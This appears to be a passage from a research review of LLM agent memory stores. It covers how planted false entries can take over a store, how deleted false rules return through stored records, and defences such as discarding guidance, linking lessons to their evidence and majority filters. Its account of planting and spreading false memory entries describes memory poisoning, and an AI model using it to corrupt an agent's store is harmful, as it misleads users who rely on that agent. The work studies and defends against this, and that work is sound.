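Of the 220 runs, 173 ended in capture, with an average false share of 95%. In another 39, the store largely cleaned itself, and the false share averaged 16%. The other eight ended in between. The median false share over all runs, 98%, is a better summary than the mean, 79%, because 150 runs finished within ten points of the median and only 18 within ten points of the mean.

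Runs end with nearly all true or nearly all false entries because models copy false entries more often as they see more of them. In a simulation, a stand-in model that answered falsely 30% of the time regardless of what it read often ended with a mix of the two. Asadolahi and colleagues' feedback model assumes that harm rises in proportion to the share of wrong entries, but Gemma's rate of false answers jumps from 10% to 93% when one more of the eight entries is false.

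True entries remain in the store after false ones take over. When Chen and colleagues built stores that were 90% false, four models gave the right answer 13% to 23% of the time. When each model answered eight times, with a new draw each time, at least one answer was right for 63% to 75% of questions, but someone without the answer key wouldn't know which one.

### Why a store can be captured against the odds

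For a store that starts 90% false, Chen and colleagues' comparison of $g$ with $f$ predicts that four of the five models will reduce the false share. But most runs of those four models ended in capture, which is the puzzle in the paper's title.

Part of the puzzle may come from the formula, which treats the eight draws as independent. For Gemma, it gives an 80% chance of a false first answer. But the program draws eight different entries out of ten, and only one of the ten is true at the start, so Gemma sees at most one true entry at the first step. The program draws that entry 80% of the time, and Gemma then answers falsely in 93% of cases. The other 20% of the time, Gemma sees only false entries. The chance of a false first answer is therefore about 94%, above the 90% of entries that are false at the start.

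By the same arithmetic, the chance that Gemma's second answer is false is about 95% if its first is false, but about 51% if its first is true, because the next draw then often contains two true entries. Chen and colleagues print two Gemma runs that fit this pattern. Both began with a draw of seven false entries and one true one. The store ended 7% false in the run where Gemma answered that draw with the true figure, and 99% false in the run where it answered with the false one.

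A small starting store can't fully explain the spread in outcomes, because they varied almost as much when the store began with 80 entries. The figures themselves may matter. When a draw contained four entries for each figure, Gemma should have had no basis for choosing between them, but it gave the false figure only 3% of the time. And in one set of runs with nine topics, all five models ended with mostly false stores on the same four topics and mostly true stores on the other five. Perhaps the models favour one of two nearly identical numbers for some arbitrary reason, and a store cleans itself when that number is the true one. This would also explain why 10 of 20 Gemma runs that began with only one false entry out of ten ended in capture.

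### Facts the model may already know

A model has no prior knowledge of an invented company to weigh against the store. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 36 real places and their capitals, using another real capital as the falsehood. They first measured how often each model knew the answer with an empty store. Prior knowledge clearly helped, but it often didn't stop the models from repeating the falsehood. When all eight entries were false, the models repeated it 71.1% of the time for the third of cases they knew least well, and 41.1% of the time for the third they knew best.

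The threshold of one in eight was tested on 360 runs that began with one false entry out of ten. In 353 of them, it correctly indicated whether the false share would rise or fall. But the copying rate came from the same run whose direction it was supposed to predict, so the test is closer to a consistency check than a forecast. Also, only 19 of the runs ended in capture, so predicting a fall every time could have been right in as many as 341.

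The runs that began with nine false entries out of ten show more about what a model's knowledge can do. On real capitals, 61 of 360 runs (17%) ended in capture. With the same two models, Granite and Ministral, 76% of runs on invented topics had ended in capture. Knowledge might not explain the whole difference, because a wrong capital may also be easier to notice than a changed digit. Still, the stores of real capitals mostly recovered without outside correction.

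Chen and colleagues expected larger models to resist capture on invented topics in more than half of runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended in capture in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20. It's hard to count this against the models, because if nine out of ten entries give the same figure for an unknown company, it is reasonable to believe them, and a more capable model would have no way to tell that they are wrong. The result doesn't show how these models would behave on facts they know.

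### Early checks and late checks

Chen and colleagues tried four ways to protect the store. In the first, the program simulated checks against an outside source by storing the true answer instead of the model's at some of the 150 steps. The number of checks stayed the same, and only their timing changed.

| Number of checks | All at the start: capture (%) | Spread evenly (%) | All at the end (%) | No checks (%) |
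|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 33 | 40 | 47 |
| 45 | 7 | 20 | 47 | 47 |

Early checks worked better because the store was still small. Adding 15 true entries to a store of ten, nine of them false, lowers the false share from 90% to 36%. Adding 15 to a store of 145 that is also 90% false lowers the share only to about 82%. Early checks also affect what the model reads for more of the run.

These percentages come from only 15 runs per setting, and the benefit of 15 early checks was smaller than Chen and colleagues had predicted. The order was the same in a larger test with 220 runs per setting. With 45 checks, the final false share averaged 59% of its highest possible value when the checks came first, 67% when they were spread out and 77% when they came last.

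**A majority rule.** The second method used no outside information. The program stored an answer only if it agreed with most of the entries the model had just seen. This helped or did no harm when the store began mostly true. When it began mostly false, the rule made things worse for all five models, because it rejected the true answers that might have cleaned the store. In a further test with three models, the final share of false entries averaged between 73% and 93% without the rule and over 99% with it. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the result applies to real systems, which use more elaborate rules. But any filter that relies only on agreement with the store has the same weakness.

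The other two methods had mixed results. One replaced a retrieved entry with the model's own previous answer. It seemed to help slightly in mostly true stores and made no consistent difference in mostly false ones. The other labelled each entry with its source. Chen and colleagues expected this to reduce capture, but it did so for only two of five models. With labels, one model's rate of false answers fell from 80% to 22%, but another's rose from 31% to 58%. Randomly assigned labels produced results closer to those with misleading labels than to those with accurate ones.

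### Another retrieval rule, and a larger sample

Most memory systems retrieve the entries most similar to the question instead of drawing them at random. When Chen and colleagues used an embedding model to retrieve entries this way, capture fell from 53% to 3% in stores that began 10% false, but rose from 93% to 100% in stores that began 90% false. The question doesn't contain the revenue figure, so true and false entries are almost equally similar to it, and in one check the program returned the same eight entries at every step. New answers then had almost no influence, so stores that began mostly true or mostly false generally stayed that way. The 1-in-8 threshold and the capture rates from the main test therefore apply only to random retrieval.

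The set-up is artificial in other ways. Researchers planted the first false entries, a real agent rarely answers the same question 150 times, and many real stores delete or replace entries. Chen and colleagues say they have no evidence on how often false entries take over in deployed systems.

They also withdrew several of their own claims, many of which rested on three invented topics per model, which was too few. In the first 15 runs, eight stores cleaned themselves and seven ended in capture, but in the larger sample 39 cleaned themselves and 173 ended in capture. Gemma looked like the most resistant model because none of its first three runs ended in capture, but 30 of the next 44 did. This undermined a claim that the methods for protecting the store did the most damage to the models best at cleaning it unaided. A near-perfect correlation between how often a model copied early on and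 how often it ended in capture also weakened in the larger sample, enough that chance could explain it.

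## Keeping rules or discarding them: how a deleted error returns

Chen and colleagues never deleted anything from their stores, but deleting a false rule may not remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call *error reproduction*. A false rule shapes what an agent does on a task, a program records the attempt, and a model later reads the record and writes a new rule with the same mistake. This can happen even if someone has deleted the first rule, because the record remains. Their remedy is to keep the records and never store rules.

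### A false rule about a desk lamp

One rule that ExpeL wrote for ALFWorld shows how the cycle could start. Some of the household tasks require the agent to look at an object under a desk lamp, which means holding the object while the lamp is on. According to the rule, the task is complete once the lamp is on and the object is in the same place, whether on the desk or in the agent's hand. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traced the rule to a record that contradicts it. In that record, the lamp was on with a pencil beside it, but the task ended only four steps later, when the agent picked up the pencil.

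With this rule in its prompt, an agent that had to look at a vase turned on the lamp, left the vase on the desk and declared the task done. It had solved the same task without a store. Lee and colleagues followed the rule no further, but the rest of the cycle might go like this:

1. A program stores the record of the vase attempt, marked as a failure.
2. Someone notices the false rule and deletes it.
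3. A model reads the record to find out what went wrong. It knows only that the attempt failed, so it guesses that the agent stopped too soon. It writes a new rule to leave the object beside the lit lamp for several steps before finishing.
4. On the next lamp task, the agent follows the new rule and waits with its hands empty.

The new rule gives different advice, but it still assumes that the agent doesn't have to hold the object.

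Wang and colleagues divide the process into three probabilities. Let $q$ be the chance that the model writes a rule from records made under a faulty rule, $\alpha$ the chance that the new rule is then faulty too, and $\eta$ the chance that the program stores it. The chance that all three happen is

$$q\,\alpha\,\eta.$$

With values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, about 11% of new rules would be stored errors of this kind. Better maintenance can lower any of the three values, for example by deleting the affected records as well as the rule. Wang and colleagues don't claim that decline is inevitable. As with Chen and colleagues' copy function, a chance above zero of storing such errors doesn't mean that they will come to dominate.

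### Guidance for one task at a time

In Wang and colleagues' alternative, Anti-Persistence, the store contains only raw records and their outcomes, plus a log of how the agent used records on each task. For a new task, a program retrieves similar records and uses them in one of four ways:

| Mode | What goes into the agent's prompt |
|---|---|
| None | Up to five similar records, unchanged |
| Imitation | Patterns of action that a model draws from successful records |
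| Strategic | A plan with subgoals, also from successful records |
| Corrective | Mistakes to avoid, from failed records and one success for contrast |

After the task, the program discards any guidance and stores the new record.

The program chooses a mode by looking up the ten most similar earlier tasks in the log. Each has a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus a small charge (0.05 by default) if the model had to write guidance. The program then gives each mode $\mu$ the score

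$$U(\mu) = \hat r(\mu) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_\mu}},$$

where $\hat r(\mu)$ is the mode's average reward, with more weight on similar and recent tasks, $N$ is the number of tasks it looked up, and $n_\mu$ is how many of them used the mode. The second term favours modes with few trials. The highest score wins, although the program also picks a mode at random 10% of the time and tries all four in turn during the first three rounds.

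Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the invented task of heating an egg and putting it on the dining table. They use $c = 0.5$ and a higher penalty for writing guidance.

| Mode | Earlier uses | Average reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Imitation | 4 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Strategic | 2 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Corrective | 2 | 0.65 | 1.19 |

The corrective mode is selected, so the model reads about three failed attempts. In one, the agent tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding. In another, it put a potato on the table before heating it, and in the third it searched cupboards for the microwave. The model writes a warning about each mistake. The agent then heats the egg and delivers it, and the program discards the warnings.

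This design sets $\eta$ to zero because the program never stores a rule. But discarding guidance prevents only the direct return of an error. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a mistaken warning could still affect the egg record, and a model could repeat the mistake when it reads that record later.

### Results after ten rounds

Wang and colleagues tested Anti-Persistence on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld with three open models: Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and then a fixed set of held-out tasks, which didn't change the store. They repeated everything with three random seeds. These are the averages over the nine combinations of model and environment after the last round:

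| What the agent had | Held-out success (%) |
|---|---|
| No store | 40.6 |
| Stored rules | 49.0 |
| Stored rules and records | 49.3 |
| Stored records | 53.5 |
| Stored records and temporary guidance | 59.9 |

Agents did better with stored rules than with no store in all nine combinations. But they did better with records alone than with rules alone in seven of the nine, and adding rules to records also lowered success in seven.

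Two versions of Anti-Persistence allow a more direct comparison. Both write guidance the same way, but one discards it and the other stores it for later tasks.

| Model and environment | No store (%) | Guidance kept (%) | Guidance discarded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 26.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 92.7 | 96.0 |
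| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |

Keeping the guidance eliminated the store's entire benefit for Llama. For Qwen, it lowered performance by only 3 to 7 points, and the agent still did far better than without a store.

These losses may have causes other than false rules. All the versions share a limit on how much text goes into the prompt, so stored guidance may crowd out useful records. Llama may also handle long or mixed prompts badly. On ScienceWorld, when given both rules and records, it averaged 1.15 calls per task, which suggests that it often stopped almost immediately.

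The size of the advantage also depends on settings. Wang and colleagues report Qwen's scores with eight other settings for how many records to retrieve, how many log entries to consult and how fast old entries lose weight. On ALFWorld, success ranged from 86.0% to 92.0%, above the 84.4% for records alone. On WebShop, it ranged from 44.7% to 50.0%, below the 50.7% for records alone. So the WebShop gain appeared only with the default settings, which may happen to suit that test.

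### How strong is the evidence for reproduction?

The agents performed better when they discarded guidance, but this doesn't show that errors passed from one rule to the next. To test for this, Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule as harmful if held-out success was at least 5 points lower on tasks where the agent retrieved it than on other tasks. They then checked whether new rules were flagged more often when they were based on records of attempts that had used a flagged rule. They were in most of the six settings, and the largest gap was 55 points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

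The link is only an association. A rule about a hard kind of task can be flagged just because agents usually fail at such tasks, and the rules descended from it will probably be about the same tasks. Wang and colleagues also don't have the number of rules in each group and haven't checked the totals against the original logs.

There is better experimental evidence for a shorter route, in which a model sees its old rules while writing new ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on a stream of grid puzzles and varied only how it updated its store:

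| How GPT-5.4 updated the store | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old rules while adding new ones | 43.2 |
| Only added rules, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Added and deleted rules, but never rewrote them | 64.0 |
| Only added rules, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Kept raw records and wrote no rules | 76.6 |

Hiding the old rules raised accuracy by 20 points, so earlier rules evidently made later ones worse. The ability to delete rules also raised accuracy by 14 points, so deletion is useful even if it can't remove every trace of an error.

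Anti-Persistence also requires a success or failure signal for each attempt. The environments supplied these outcomes, which determined both the mode and which records the model read as successes or failures. Wang and colleagues didn't test an agent that grades its own attempts.

A similar design from a month earlier, *Just-in-Time Memory* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), doesn't use outcomes while it runs. Instead, the agent's own model judges each attempt, and the program stores only the records that the model approves. A model called the *curator* then reads the retrieved records together with the new task and writes guidance that is never stored. For example, it might use the same household record to suggest how to heat an object in one task and where to put it in another. On WebShop, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as both curator and agent, this scored 61.0%, compared with 41.0% for SkillOS, a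 system that writes its lessons before it receives the next task. Zhou and colleagues got their best results by training a curator on true rewards, which changes its weights, but the 61.0% involved no training.

### Where stored rules helped

Stored rules raised models' scores in tests at IBM. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had each model write one to three lessons after every training attempt on AppWorld and then merge near-duplicates. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 79.8% to 89.3% with all 191 of its own rules in the prompt, but only to 82.7% when it condensed its lessons to twelve rules. For GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model, the full set of 199 rules raised the score from 39.9% to 51.2%, and a selection of about 29 rules per task raised it to 55.4%.

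These results contradict Wang and colleagues less than they seem to. The pipeline wrote its rules in one pass over the training attempts, so a false rule had little chance to affect the records used to write later rules. The benchmark also reported which attempts had succeeded.

Even so, some of the rules were wrong. Several attempts led to the same advice, to stop reading a long list when a page contains fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had solved without rules. Counting the attempts that supported each rule would have made this one look reliable. People noticed the mistake and rewrote the rule.

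Zhang and colleagues also found cases where rules did better than records. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 74% of tasks with ACE's rules, which were written without access to the true answers, and at most 70% with raw records. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini did better with records, reaching 92%, compared with 79% with the same kind of rules.

On WebShop, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5, a stronger model, check each of Qwen's new rules before storing it. The filter raised success with stored rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the approved rules to Anti-Persistence, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Rules that help an agent with no better guidance may still interfere with guidance written for the task. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for this test.

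Removing bad rules after use worked less well. Wang and colleagues adapted AutoRefine, which deletes the least successful fifth of its well-tested rules every two rounds. It averaged 46.7% over the nine combinations, slightly below the 49.0% for ordinary stored rules. Their version also changed how the agent wrote and retrieved rules, so the deletions may not explain the lower score.

### Lessons linked to their evidence

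WikiTrace, the system that Lee and colleagues proposed in November 2026, keeps the rules but lets the agent check them. It has three layers:

- short lessons, each with a note on when it applies and whether it came from a success or a failure
- a summary of each training attempt, with the model's explanation of the outcome
- the raw record of the attempt

Each lesson links to the summary and the record behind it. The agent starts with all the lessons in its prompt. Its instructions are to open the linked files if a lesson is too vague to act on, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt, and again whenever an action fails. In the desk lamp case, the record would have shown that the task ended when the agent picked up the pencil.

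Lee and colleagues compared WikiTrace with an agent that had the same lessons but no links. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight sets of tasks, including ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and AppWorld, with three trials of each. The last column is the share of failures on tasks that the agent usually solved without a store.

| What the agent had | Average score | Failures on tasks it could already solve (%) |
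|---|---|---|
| No store | 79.5 | 9.7 |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5 |
| Lessons with links | 90.2 | 4.5 |

AWM, ReasoningBank and ExpeL averaged between 80.3 and 81.7. WikiTrace cost 17% more per task than the lessons alone.

The 9.7% in the first row comes from rerunning the agent without a store, so luck alone makes it fail many tasks it can solve. A model judge examined 355 failures, all on tasks the agent had solved in all three runs without a store. It traced 52% of them to a lesson the agent had followed, and in 20% the lesson itself was false. False or misplaced lessons caused 13 failures with links and 26 without them.

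Access to the records may not explain the whole improvement. On the simulated text tasks, WikiTrace also did better than the lessons-only agent in runs where it never opened a record. The instruction to question certain lessons alone may have made the agent more selective, since it reported using fewer lessons. The lead was 1.6 to 4.7 points larger when the agent opened a record, but the agent chose when to open one, so the records may not have caused the difference.

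Lee and colleagues built the store once, from attempts made without any lessons. No stored rule had influenced the records, so they were an unusually independent check. In a store that keeps growing, the record behind a lesson might come from an agent that was following an earlier false rule. The environment's replies in that record would still be accurate, but the record might never show the correct action. So the experiment doesn't show whether links would stop an agent from reproducing errors. Lee and colleagues also didn't compare WikiTrace with discarding.

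Links can also make deletion more thorough. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested what happens when an entry is deleted, corrected or goes out of date. In six existing memory systems, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries stayed in use. Their own system reduces this to zero by withdrawing everything derived from the entry, then restores only what it can rebuild and check. *PACMI* (2026) applies the same idea to agents' notes and traces it to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that withdrew a conclusion when its justification failed.

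The guarantee holds only if the links are complete. To cover error reproduction, the links would have to show both which attempt each rule came from and which rules were in the prompt during each attempt. Jayaram and colleagues found that an early version of their software silently lost such information when it merged rules.

A last approach keeps the rules and tries to measure each one's value. In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the agent repeat a task with one retrieved rule missing at a time. If $R$ is 1 for success with all the retrieved rules and $R^{-i}$ is the result without rule $i$, the rule's contribution is $R - R^{-i}$. A separately trained model uses these results to estimate how likely each rule is to help with a new task, and how certain that estimate is. The certainty estimate helps distinguish a rule that worked once from one that worked 97 times in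 100, but the method requires true outcomes and several extra attempts per task.

### Why would agents use temporary guidance?

Keeping guidance rather than discarding it lowered Llama's score on ALFWorld by 28 points. This is surprising because *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* found that agents in ExpeL and other systems often ignore their rules, and an ignored rule should be harmless. Crowding could explain the drop, because even an ignored rule takes up space that a useful record could have filled.

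Another surprise is that written guidance did better than records. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the program chose to replace the records with guidance on 69% to 82% of tasks, depending on the model and environment. Replacing them should have lowered success if agents always relied on records and disregarded advice. A likely explanation is that a stored rule has to cover unseen tasks, so it tends to be vague, while temporary guidance can name objects in the current task, such as the egg and the microwave.

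Another test by Wang and colleagues suggests that agents do use specific advice. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of rules for 30 AppWorld tasks, one correct and one false on the same subject. Qwen solved 40% of the tasks with the correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with the false ones. Compared with having no rules, it solved five more tasks with the correct rules and only one fewer with the false ones. Perhaps the agent noticed that the false rules didn't work, or perhaps it was already failing most of the tasks they could have spoiled.

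Neither result shows that the content of the temporary guidance produced the gains in the main experiment. Wang and colleagues didn't test the guidance by replacing it with symbols or irrelevant remarks, a test that ReasoningBank's stored rules failed.
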